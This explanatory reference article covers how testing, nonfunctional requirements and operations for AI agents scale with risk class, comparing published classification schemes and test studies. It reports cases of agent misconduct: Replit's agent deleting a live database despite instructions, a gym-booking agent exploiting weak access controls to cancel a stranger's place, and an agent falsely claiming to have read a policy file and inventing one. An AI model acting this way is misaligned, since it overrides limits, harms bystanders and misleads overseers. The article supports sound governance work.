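# How testing, nonfunctional requirements and operations for AI agents should scale with risk

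## What an AI agent is and what a risk class changes

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. A person supplies the goal, such as finding out why a payment page fails and fixing it, and the model works out the steps, such as which file to open, when to run a test and when to stop. Companies and governments use agents to write code, answer customers, handle internal support requests and draft reports. The harm an agent can do varies widely between these uses, and so do the precautions that are justified. An agent's risk class determines which requirements it must meet. The class depends on the harm the agent could do and how likely that harm is.

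Many programs contain an AI model but are not agents. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations that adopt agents, classifies a system as automation rather than an agent if people have scripted every step in advance. According to IBM's *What is the agent development lifecycle (ADLC)?*, a language model and a good prompt are enough to sort customer emails into categories, but answering them takes an agent.

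### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), breaks an agent into components. The central component is a model, usually a large language model, that produces plans and requests as text. Instructions in plain language set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. Tools connect the model to other systems so it can query a database, run code or make a payment.

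The model cannot do any of those things by itself. It outputs a request for a tool, the program around it carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model as new input. This loop repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or something stops it. Around the loop, controls restrict the agent by denying access to some data, blocking suspicious actions or making it wait for a person's approval. Logging records what happened.

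Most of an AI agent is ordinary software, which people can inspect, restrict and replace. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue for treating the whole agent as the system under development, because its behaviour comes from the interaction between model, program, settings and tools. A requirement that addresses only the model leaves out most of that system.

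### Authority and autonomy

Authority is the set of actions an agent may take, such as reading, writing, paying or deploying. The agent's tools and the permissions on them determine its authority. Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own steps without a person directing it. Its instructions and the amount of human involvement determine how autonomous it is. Authority and autonomy are easy to confuse because the most powerful agents have plenty of both.

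IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent. In its narrowest form, the agent sees a list of file names, must ask before opening a file, and cannot write to files or access the web. With more autonomy and little more authority, it can search and read every file to find the cause of a bug, but cannot change anything. With wide authority and little autonomy, it can browse the web and modify files, but a person approves each step or it follows steps in a fixed order. In its widest form, it browses, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result on its own.

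IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and it counts the scope of an agent's actions under impact and its autonomy under likelihood. An agent that can deploy code can cause damage in a single bad run. An agent that can only read may misdiagnose the same bug repeatedly without changing the code, though it might still show someone a file they should not see.

Instructions are a poor way to limit an agent's authority. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. If the assistant had lacked permission to delete the database, it could not have done so, whatever its instructions were. IMDA therefore recommends using access controls to block forbidden tools rather than prompting the agent not to call them.

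### From requirements to retirement

*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) describes agents as passing through much the same stages as other software. In the requirements stage for the software engineering agent, the team writes down which bugs it should fix, how quickly, and which systems it must never touch. During design, the team chooses a model, tools, permissions and the points at which a person must approve its actions. The team then builds the program that connects the model to the code. To test the agent, the team might give it old bugs with known fixes inside a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no damage.

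The team releases the agent, often to a few users first, once it has passed a release gate, a checkpoint that requires stated evidence. In operation, staff monitor the agent and deal with its failures. Any change, such as a new model, a reworded instruction or an extra tool, sends the team back to earlier stages. To retire the agent, the team switches it off, and the World Economic Forum also advises organisations to revoke its credentials and hand its tasks to a person or a successor, since automated actions can otherwise continue unsupervised.

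Research covers these stages unevenly. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers and found that testing had the largest share of the contributions and requirements the smallest. Controlled evaluations were common, but evidence from sustained operation was much less so. Advice on how to run and change agents therefore relies heavily on what companies report about their own systems.

### What is new when software picks its own steps

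A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. It normally produces the same output for the same input, and when it fails, someone can usually trace the failure to a defect in the code. An agent may handle the same request differently from one time to the next.

Rabanser and colleagues measured how much agents' results vary when they repeat a task. They ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service, and repeated every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, they set the model's randomness control to zero. Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time; four successes out of five give 0.36. Consistency of outcomes was low across all the models,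 and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The exact levels may not carry over to other work, because the study used only two benchmarks with one tool set-up each, but a buyer can still learn very little from one successful demonstration.

Long chains of steps make failure more likely. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and nothing catches mistakes, the whole chain succeeds about 82% of the time. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chain succeeds only about 36% of the time. These figures are too low for agents that notice and repair some of their own errors, but an error can also grow as later steps rely on it. IMDA gives the example of a supply agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

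When an agent takes many steps, the cause of a failure is also harder to find. Ge and colleagues describe a research system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a lead agent sends several others to search. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The engineers could not tell whether poor queries, badly chosen sources or failing tools were to blame until they added a trace of each step.

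Many agents depend on a model that they reach over the internet from a provider. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that the provider can change such a model without giving it a new version number, whereas conventional software dependencies have versions that a team tests and adopts deliberately. In their small trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect the provider changed the model silently, but with only three to five runs per prompt, ordinary variation could explain the result equally well. A team that depends on the model has the same difficulty telling the two apart. Model retirement is more predictable. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers withdraw a version within 12 to 18 months of its general release, so an agent that stays in use longer than its model must move to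 another one, and the team should treat that move as a full release.

Changes to the settings and instructions around a model can do as much damage as changes to the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent got worse for users in March and April 2026 while the model stayed the same. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model worked. On April 16, it added an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt code quality in combination with other prompt changes, and withdrew it four days later. Anthropic reports that neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the problems at first. A customer with fewer tests is unlikely to do better, which is a good reason to keep monitoring an agent long after it has passed its tests.

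### What the class changes

A functional requirement specifies what a system must do, such as a software engineering agent proposing a fix for every reported bug. A nonfunctional requirement specifies how well the system must work, such as the agent spending at most two dollars per bug. Service operations is the work of running the system after release. If the agent starts failing at night, an on-call engineer receives an alert, pauses the agent and resumes the waiting work.

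A risk class usually changes few of an agent's functional requirements. An agent that fixes bugs in a hobby website and one that fixes bugs in a hospital's prescription system may have the same functional requirements, but the hospital needs far more evidence before release, a faster way to stop the agent, fuller records and a named person on call.

Giving the hobbyist the hospital's requirements would waste effort and money on reviews, repeated tests and staffed support when there is little harm to prevent. It might also backfire. Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026) argues that heavy restrictions on simple agents slow delivery and drive "shadow development", in which staff build agents out of the reviewers' sight, while light restrictions on autonomous agents raise security and compliance risk. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut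 down autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after an incident. However, Gartner sells advice on the subject, and it gives no measurements of shadow development. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also argue, on conceptual grounds, that identical standards for very different agents produce needless barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight.

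Human attention may be the better reason to scale controls with risk. The World Economic Forum warns that when agents ask for approval very often, reviewers start to approve requests out of habit. Each request to approve a harmless action leaves them with less attention for a payment or a deletion. The argument for strict controls on high-risk agents is simpler. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its output, yet be unacceptable where its output is the final action.

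Proportionate requirements have a weakness because a risk class applies to one agent, while many agents in an organisation may share a model. A flaw in that model affects all of them at once. For example, a thousand note-sorting assistants, each nearly harmless on its own, could together leak a thousand people's notes. Light requirements for each agent are safer if somebody also tracks what the agents share.

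### Five classes

Published schemes classify agents differently. Gartner uses four levels of autonomy. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, uses five levels of agency. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores each agent on twelve dimensions. The five-class scale below was made for this reference and has no official standing. It sorts agents by where the effects of a failure occur.

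| Class | Where the effects land | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, single-owner tool | On the one person who uses the agent and answers for it | A personal assistant on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, that compiles research for its owner |
| 2, team tool | Inside the group that shares the agent | Agents at the professional services firm PwC Singapore that draft sections of internal reports for staff to check |
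| 3, organisation-wide service | On systems that many parts of an organisation depend on | An agent at the software company Dayos that reads every internal IT request and settles simple ones, such as password resets |
| 4, public or regulated service | On customers, citizens or markets, or in a field where the law sets special duties | An agent that helps citizens apply for social assistance |
| 5, sovereign-level system | On a state function, or on infrastructure a country depends on | A hypothetical agent that switches lines on a national power grid |

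The first four examples come from IMDA's case studies, though IMDA does not assign them these classes. "Sovereign" has several meanings in AI policy; here it refers to the function an agent performs. Google and Singapore government agencies ran the social assistance agent as an experiment and checked whether it could leave irrelevant personal details out of an application. It included them in a significant number of cases. At Class 4, such a mistake harms citizens who had no part in setting the agent's limits.

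An agent's class depends on its effects, not on who built or owns it. An assistant that an employee installs to sort their own notes is Class 1. If the employee then gives it write access to the company's customer database, it moves to Class 3, and once it starts answering customers it moves to Class 4, even though it still has one owner and runs on the same laptop. The World Economic Forum similarly recommends that home-made agents enter formal governance when they begin to interact with enterprise systems, work across teams or take actions with significant consequences, such as legal or financial ones. An agent owned by a ministry is still Class 1 if it only sorts one official's reading list.

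## How an agent is given a risk class

To assign an agent a risk class, an assessor has to work out what it could do, to whom, and how easily it could go wrong. Some published methods add up features of the agent, such as its memory and permissions, while others consider where people use it or rate each of its actions separately, so the same agent can rank at the top of one scheme and near the bottom of another.

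### Scoring an agent with ARC

ARC, the framework Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, is a detailed example of the scoring approach. The assessor first records the agent's name, industry, region and type, such as coding assistant or transaction agent. The assessor then uses a checklist to establish how agentic the system is, for instance whether it pursues a goal, works in repeated cycles and has a defined stopping point, but the checklist does not affect the result.

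Next, the assessor picks one of five autonomy levels, each named after the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who directs every action. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who plans and acts with the agent. At level 3, the agent leads and consults the user about preferences. At level 4, the user only approves actions in specified risky situations, and at level 5, the user can only watch.

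The assessor then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | The agent acts, and a person can intervene | No live oversight |
| Decision scope | One task | A domain or function | The whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps with possible knock-on effects | Continuous feedback loops |
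| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions in full |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Cross-domain or third-party systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | A team or department | The whole enterprise or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or cascading effects |
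| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public or harmless data | Internal or confidential data | Regulated or most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | No combining of data | Limited combining | Combining across sessions or by inference |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external paths |

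Blast radius is the range of people and systems that one failure can reach, and egress paths are the ways data can leave. The assessor averages the scores, skipping any dimension that does not apply to that type of agent, and notes the highest single score. The tier follows from three rules:

- Tier 1 (low risk) requires a 1 on every dimension and an average below 1.5.
- Tier 2 (medium risk) applies if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy level 3 or 4 also lifts a borderline agent into this tier.
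- Tier 3 (high risk) applies if any score is 3 or the autonomy level is 5.

Each tier has a set of controls. Tier 1 calls for documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 controls include limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. For Tier 3, Liu and colleagues list third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and suggest that the board may need to approve the agent. A final checklist of factors, such as credit decisions or personal data, affects the controls recommended in ARC but not the tier.

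A single 3 puts an agent in the top tier because averages can hide severe risks. Suppose a doctor uses an assistant that looks up one patient's record at a time. It can only read, connects to one system, keeps no memory and waits for the doctor before each step. It scores 1 on eleven dimensions and 3 on data sensitivity, because the law regulates medical records. Its average is 14/12, or about 1.17, which alone would put it in Tier 1. Liu and colleagues' example of an ordinary knowledge assistant, with ten 1s and two 2s, has the same average. Their highest scores differ, which puts the doctor's assistant in Tier 3 and the knowledge assistant in Tier 2.

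The average never decides a tier. Liu and colleagues keep it to separate low from medium risk, but under their rules the highest score already does that. The average can reach 1.5 only if at least one score is above 1, and any score above 1 rules out Tier 1.

The same rule rates a private notes assistant with long-term memory strangely high. Its score of 3 on persistence puts it in Tier 3, the tier Liu and colleagues give to surgical robots and autonomous vehicles, even if it scores 1 on everything else. On the five-class scale it is Class 1, because a failure affects only its owner. ARC is meant for organisations rather than hobbyists, but a company whose staff use hundreds of such assistants would have the same problem.

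These rules put almost every agent above Tier 1. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 531,441 combinations. Leaving the autonomy level aside, one combination leads to Tier 1, 4,095 lead to Tier 2 and the rest, over 99%, lead to Tier 3. Real agents are not spread evenly over the combinations, but of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is in Tier 2, although elsewhere in the paper they expect such tools to be in Tier 1.

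Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that ARC is too strict, and reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. This argument is convincing for dimensions that describe the harm itself, such as irreversible actions or regulated data, but much less so for long-term memory, which does little damage unless the agent remembers something sensitive or acts on something false. An organisation could keep the rule for action authority, blast radius, reversibility and data sensitivity, and treat a 3 on any other dimension as a reason to look more closely.

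Liu and colleagues do not report testing whether ARC's tiers predict incidents. The scores for the seven agents are illustrative, so the cut-offs are based on judgement.

### Schemes that measure something else

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a framework for supervising agents while they run, propose an Agency-Risk Index. It covers autonomy, adaptability (how far the agent changes its behaviour in response to feedback) and continuity (how much it carries over between sessions). The assessor scores four capabilities from 0 to 3 in each of these dimensions, so each dimension has a maximum of 12. The index is

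ARI = ⅓ × (*A*/12 + *D*/12 + *C*/12)

where *A*, *D* and *C* are the total scores for autonomy, adaptability and continuity. This is the same as adding up all twelve scores and dividing by 36. The result runs from 0 to 1 and sorts agents into four tiers:

- basic agency, up to 0.25
- semi-agentic, above 0.25 and up to 0.50
- highly capable, above 0.50 and up to 0.75
- fully agentic, above 0.75

Agents in higher tiers get more safeguards and more frequent monitoring.

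The index measures how independent and changeable an agent is, but not how much harm it could do. A payroll agent that follows a fixed procedure, learns nothing and remembers nothing, with 3 points for autonomy and none for the rest, has an index of 0.08. That puts it in the lowest tier, even if it pays out millions every month. A notes assistant that remembers everything (12 points), adapts to its owner (6) and plans some of its own steps (6) has an index of 0.67 and would be monitored more closely. Averaging hides extremes here too, since an agent with full marks for autonomy and zero elsewhere reaches only 0.33.

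The three separate scores are more useful than the index. Wang and colleagues argue that autonomy calls for controls on permissions, adaptability for monitoring of behaviour, and continuity for oversight of stored information. A team can use the scores to choose which controls an agent needs and decide how strict they should be on some other basis. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on more than 1,000 synthetic scenarios, but they measured how well the framework detects violations, not whether the index predicts harm.

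Singapore's IMDA framework lists five factors that affect the impact of a failure: how much error the field tolerates, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the scope of the agent's actions, and their reversibility. Another five affect the likelihood of failure: autonomy, the complexity of the task, access to external systems, reliance on an outside provider, and the complexity of the system. External access is on both lists for different reasons. An agent that sends data to outside services can leak the data or overload the services, which raises the impact. An agent that reads the open web can encounter prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in a page, and this raises the likelihood.

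IMDA gives no scores, weights or tiers, so two organisations could apply the same ten factors and reach different conclusions. But neither would have to treat long-term memory as seriously as an irreversible payment.

Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* classifies every AI system twice. One classification is a risk level, which depends mostly on the data the system uses and the actions it can take. Low-risk systems include those that only search and summarise harmless data. Moderate-risk systems can use internal business data and a few tools within a defined workflow. High-risk systems can change sensitive data, work across core systems without human oversight or take actions that are hard to reverse. Low-risk systems need a self-deployment checklist, moderate-risk systems also need accuracy testing and regular monitoring, and high-risk systems also need an annual review and a tested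 kill switch.

Stanford also classifies agents by where they act and who receives their output. An individual agent works under one person's credentials, and its main danger is that sensitive data leaves the university. An internal workflow agent often has elevated privileges, so a wrong setting or a model error can cause widespread damage. An external-facing agent deals with applicants, patients, donors or the public, and its mistakes can bring legal liability. Together, the two classifications distinguish a harmless public chatbot from a dangerous internal tool, which a single scale cannot do.

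All four schemes match the five classes only roughly:

| Scheme | Closest match | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues' ARC | Blast radius 1 is Class 1, 2 is Class 2, and 3 covers Classes 3 to 5 | The overall tier can put a private notes assistant beside a power-grid agent |
| Wang and colleagues' index | None | A rigid payroll agent scores below a notes assistant |
| IMDA's factors | Impact factors help to set the class, and likelihood factors show how strict to be within it | There are no levels to map |
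| Stanford's categories | Individual is Class 1, internal workflow is Class 2 or 3, external-facing is Class 4 | Stanford lists résumé screening as internal, but it affects job applicants, which makes it Class 4; no category matches Class 5 |

A team can place an agent on the five-class scale by starting from its permissions instead of its description. For each action the agent could take, the team asks who the worst plausible failure would harm, and the answer with the widest reach sets the class. The team can then use IMDA's likelihood factors to help decide whether the agent needs the lighter or heavier end of that class's requirements. The class applies to a particular use of the agent. The World Economic Forum likewise recommends a separate authorisation for each workflow, even when several use the same agent technology.

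### Classing actions instead of agents

One class for a whole agent can be too blunt, because most agents mix trivial and dangerous work. Dayos, whose agent handles internal IT requests, dealt with this by classing the work. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, the company scored every type of request before the agent went live, using three questions:

1. How bad is it if the agent gets this wrong?
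2. Can someone undo the action?
3. Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The requests fell into three tiers based on the answers. About 60% of requests, such as password resets and status inquiries, have low severity and are fully reversible. The agent proposes a solution, the user accepts or objects, and no engineer takes part, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30%, such as corrections to the links between business systems, are moderately severe and partly reversible. The agent investigates and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The last 10%, which include production deployments and security changes, are off limits to the agent.

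Classing the agent by its most dangerous possible task would have forced engineers to check every password reset, while classing it by its most common task might have let it deploy code alone. Dayos reports that the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case shows that a company can run such a scheme, but Dayos gives no error rates, so we don't know how many mistakes get through.

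The scheme depends on putting each ticket in the right tier, and the agent itself reads the tickets and judges their urgency and complexity. Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier and permission changes in the highest, yet granting an access request usually changes someone's permissions. Reversibility can also be a misleading measure of risk. An engineer can undo a password reset, but if the agent reset the password for an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor has already read. It is therefore safest to withhold the credentials for the most dangerous actions from the agent, so that a misread ticket cannot lead to one.

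An agent still needs a risk class when its actions have their own tiers. The class determines requirements for the whole service, such as how quickly it must recover from a failure, while the tiers determine what the agent may do alone. The Dayos agent remains Class 3 because many parts of the company depend on it.

### A personal tool that harmed a stranger

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, which advises Australians on cyber security, published a notice about an assistant that had booked gym classes for its owner (ASD, 2026). The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) identifies the owner as Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, who was experimenting with OpenClaw and a Claude model. The agent found weak access controls in the gym's software and used them to book classes earlier than the rules allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting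 list for a class and asked whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel another customer's place, and removed the person at the top of the list. Bird told it to reverse the change, but it could not.

ASD describes this as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the literal goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. The details come from Bird's account, and retellings differ on some of them. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent booked months beyond the normal limit, while The Indian Express reports weeks. All three sources agree that a stranger lost a place.

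By its description, this agent was Class 1, because it had a trivial task and one user, who was responsible for it. But it could act on a website that other people also used, so it could affect them too. A fault in the gym's software made it able to cancel other people's bookings, which nobody had given it permission to do. A class based on the agent's intended task, or even on the permissions its owner meant to give it, can therefore be too low.

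A lost place on a waiting list still wouldn't justify holding a gym assistant to every requirement for a public service. Classing the assistant's actions, as Dayos does, makes more sense. It can read timetables freely, but must ask its owner before it changes anything on someone else's system. ASD similarly advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person review actions that involve outside services or other users. Approval only helps if the request describes the action properly, since Bird might well have approved a request to "move up the waiting list".

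### When agents work together or cross boundaries

An agent's class can also rise because of what it connects to. Under ARC, a group of agents takes the highest tier of any member, but that tier may be too low. Suppose one agent can read confidential customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can email outsiders but cannot access the records. Each might be in Tier 2. If they can exchange messages, the records can leave the company even though neither agent has gained a permission. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data moves through a system. The same kind of map for confidential data would show this path.

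The World Economic Forum therefore treats agents that work together as one system for authorisation. It also recommends that an agent acting for another have only the permissions that both hold. In the example above, this limit would stop the record reader from using the email agent to send anything, because the record reader has no permission to send. The limit would not prevent every failure, since a group of agents can break a policy even if each one works as designed.

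*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives some evidence that connecting agents adds new kinds of failure. It cites Cemri and colleagues, who found that about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. It also describes a study by Barrak of agents that plan, execute and criticise in turn. In that study, a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. Adding an agent to check another is therefore not enough reason to lower the risk class.

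Boundaries between organisations matter because they limit who can fix a problem. The World Economic Forum separates three contexts: agents inside one organisation, agents from several organisations on one shared platform, and agents that meet across platforms with no central authority. Reid and colleagues make nearly the same division, based on the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents. Inside one company, staff can inspect and stop every agent. On a shared platform, they depend on the platform's rules. Across platforms, they may not know who runs the other agent. A buyer's agent and a vendor's agent may also have different spending limits and approval rules that nobody has the authority to reconcile.

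An organisation can cross such a boundary without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers may look as if one organisation controls it, until a customer sends their own agent. The system then includes an agent that the organisation neither chose nor controls.

Context tiers cannot replace risk classes because they do not measure harm. An agent that reserves lunch tables across the open web is in the highest context tier but can do little damage, while an agent that manages a national grid may operate entirely within one organisation. However, extending an internal service beyond the organisation usually moves it from Class 3 to Class 4, because its mistakes then affect outsiders. It also means that the organisation no longer manages some of the controls.

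### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has no separate class for agents. It sorts AI systems by use into prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with disclosure duties, and everything else. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a machine. It can also qualify because its intended use falls in a field listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. An agent is therefore high-risk when it screens job applicants but not when it sorts supplier brochures. Because the Act's duties depend on use, they apply to agents even though it has no rules written for them. Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the Act fails to consider agentic AI because it predates the spread of agents.

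Class 4 covers fields where the law sets special duties, so most Annex III uses belong there, though agents in critical infrastructure can reach Class 5. Legal duties alone can raise an agent's class. An agent that ranks a company's staff for promotion affects only people inside the company, which suggests Class 3, but employment is an Annex III field, so the agent moves to Class 4.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to settle doubtful cases. Under the draft, several agents that work towards one high-risk decision count as a single high-risk system, so a company cannot escape the duties by splitting the work. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that human involvement does not remove high-risk status either, because it does not change a system's purpose or field of use. Human oversight is one of the duties for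 a high-risk system. Dayos, by contrast, uses the feasibility of human review as one of the questions that set its tiers. For classing a whole agent, it is safer to set the class first and then require oversight, as the Commission does, because otherwise a reviewer who approves requests out of habit could lower an agent's class while adding hardly any protection.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and according to the National Law Review it entered into force on July 27, days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. Those duties will now apply from December 2, 2027, and the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

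The Federal Reserve's guidance SR 26-2 covers how American banks should manage the risks of their models, but Liu and colleagues note that it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. They nevertheless cite the guidance as a reason to put any customer-facing transaction agent in at least Tier 2. A bank may sensibly use the guidance for its agents, but it has to decide on their classes itself, and other duties, such as consumer protection, still apply.

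### Objections to risk classes

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed categories suit AI poorly. Systems change after they are classified and can fall between definitions, and outdated standards may hold back useful systems. A cut-off also puts agents with nearly equal scores in different classes. On Wang and colleagues' scale, an agent with an index of 0.50 is semi-agentic, and one with 0.51 is highly capable. Engin and Hand would measure systems along continuous dimensions and let the thresholds adapt.

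They keep categories for practical guidance. Categories seem hard to avoid because many requirements are all-or-nothing, such as having an engineer on call at night, even if risk is continuous. Their argument is a good reason to keep the detailed scores behind a class, to show when an agent is near a boundary, and to classify the agent again when its tools, permissions or use change. Liu and colleagues concede that ARC gives only a snapshot and recommend reassessment after such changes.

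*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that risk matrices, which combine a rating for likelihood with one for impact, can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a company multiplies two ratings from 1 to 3. It rates a yearly likelihood below 10% as 1 and one above 50% as 3, and it rates a loss between $10,000 and $100,000 as 2 and a greater loss as 3. An agent with a 9% chance of losing $1 million scores 1 × 3 = 3, while an agent with a 60% chance of losing $90,000 scores 3 × 2 = 6. The expected losses are $90,000 and $54,000, so the agent with the smaller expected loss gets the higher score. The paper also found that matrices can do worse than chance when more frequent harms tend to be less severe, which is a plausible pattern for agents.

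ARC avoids this error because it does not multiply likelihood by impact, but it cannot rank a notes assistant against a surgical robot when both are in its top tier. Classes are better for setting minimum requirements than for prioritising spending. If an organisation has usable figures for the size and frequency of losses, it should compare expected losses directly and consider the worst case separately.

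Assessors may also disagree about the scores, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge are subjective. In one of their examples, a typical transaction agent makes purchases and payments but scores 1 on action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. A 3, the score for full transaction authority, would have moved it from Tier 2 to Tier 3. If two assessors agree on each of the twelve dimensions 95% of the time, and agreement on one dimension is independent of agreement on the others, they agree on all twelve only about 54% of the time. Many disagreements would leave the tier unchanged, but a single disputed 3 can change it. Two people can score an agent separately and write down how they settled their differences. It also helps to ask about facts, such as whether the agent's credentials allow it to make a payment, instead of asking whether its authority is "high".

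Facts are also the best defence against teams that score their own agents too low. A lower class saves the team time and money, which gives it a reason to describe a payment tool as an assistant that "supports" payments. This is an argument from incentives, not a measured effect, but the remedy is simple. Someone outside the team can compare the form with the agent's actual permissions and connections, and a person who does not benefit from the release can approve the class. Personal agents have neither check. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers can approve their own use whether they have accepted the risk or never considered it. Class 1 agents therefore have to rely on safe default settings for much of the protection that a reviewer provides elsewhere.

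## How much testing each class needs

The higher an agent's risk class, the more its team should test it before release. A test gives the agent a task and compares what it does with what it should do. As the class rises, the team should check more of the agent's behaviour, use a more realistic setting, repeat each case more often, try harder to make the agent fail, and bring in testers who are more independent of the builders. For Classes 4 and 5, testing alone still cannot show that the agent is safe enough.

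*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Trustworthy Agent Development Lifecycle with six phases: specification, design, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. For each phase, it lists activities, the evidence a team should produce and a decision gate that depends on risk. The risk tiers run from low, such as drafts that a person reviews, to critical, such as healthcare and infrastructure. Nobody has yet validated the lifecycle in practice.

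### What to test

The simplest test checks only whether the agent reached the right result. IMDA recommends also checking whether it followed the organisation's procedures, asked for approval when it had to, called the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and handled errors. If a refund agent pays the right customer the right amount but opens five other customers' records on the way, only a test of its steps would catch the problem.

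The Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes measured this difference in a joint exercise, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). They built 11 scenarios of routine work, such as onboarding staff and handling refunds, with no attacker involved. Each institute ran three unnamed models ten times on every scenario, for 660 runs in total. For each task, the testers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no conditions covering whether the agent did the job and whether it handled sensitive data properly. In Singapore's tests, the best model met every correctness condition in 64 of 109 runs, but in 21 of those 64 it broke at least one safety condition, which a test of correctness alone would have missed.

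A weak agent can look safe because it never gets far enough to do damage. If it fails to send an email, it cannot leak anything in that email. Because of this kind of failure, 82% of the safety conditions never applied to the weakest model in Korea's runs. The institutes left those conditions out of the safety score and reported how many there were, and other testers should do the same.

Tests should also include broken tools. In one run, an agent could not open the company's data-sharing policy but claimed it had read the file. It then made up a policy and followed it. Nobody would have seen this behavior if every tool in the test had worked.

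If an agent passes doubtful cases to a person, its team should also test whether it picks the right ones. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings matched their average success better than older models' ratings did, but on the general assistant benchmark they were no better at distinguishing successes from failures. Calibration alone isn't enough, because an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for choosing which tasks a person should check.

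### How realistic the setting is

Models may behave differently when they detect a test. The Singapore institute had earlier seen agents treat scenarios as artificial when the data contained obvious placeholders, such as addresses at example.com. For the joint exercise, the institutes used realistic names and addresses, copied the interfaces of real tools, and had another model play the user. The model playing the user sometimes invented details and misled the agent, which caused some new errors.

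The experiment with the social assistance agent was part of a wider trial in which Google and several Singapore government agencies tested agents on real websites. The trial began in August 2025 and lasted about four months, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026). These were computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and operate a browser as a person would. The trial covered three uses:

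- **Checking government websites.** The agent found the faults that testers had planted, including dead pages, filler text and mismatched web addresses.
- **Testing the safety of chatbots.** The testers gave the agent real jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules, in varied lengths, languages and formats. The agent coped with the languages and formats, but it had trouble copying long responses accurately from screenshots. A set of short prompts would have hidden that fault.
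- **Helping citizens apply for social assistance.** The agent's reasoning log showed two causes for the needless personal details in its applications. Sometimes it judged the details relevant, and sometimes it presumed that it had to pass on everything it knew. The team could then write more specific instructions.

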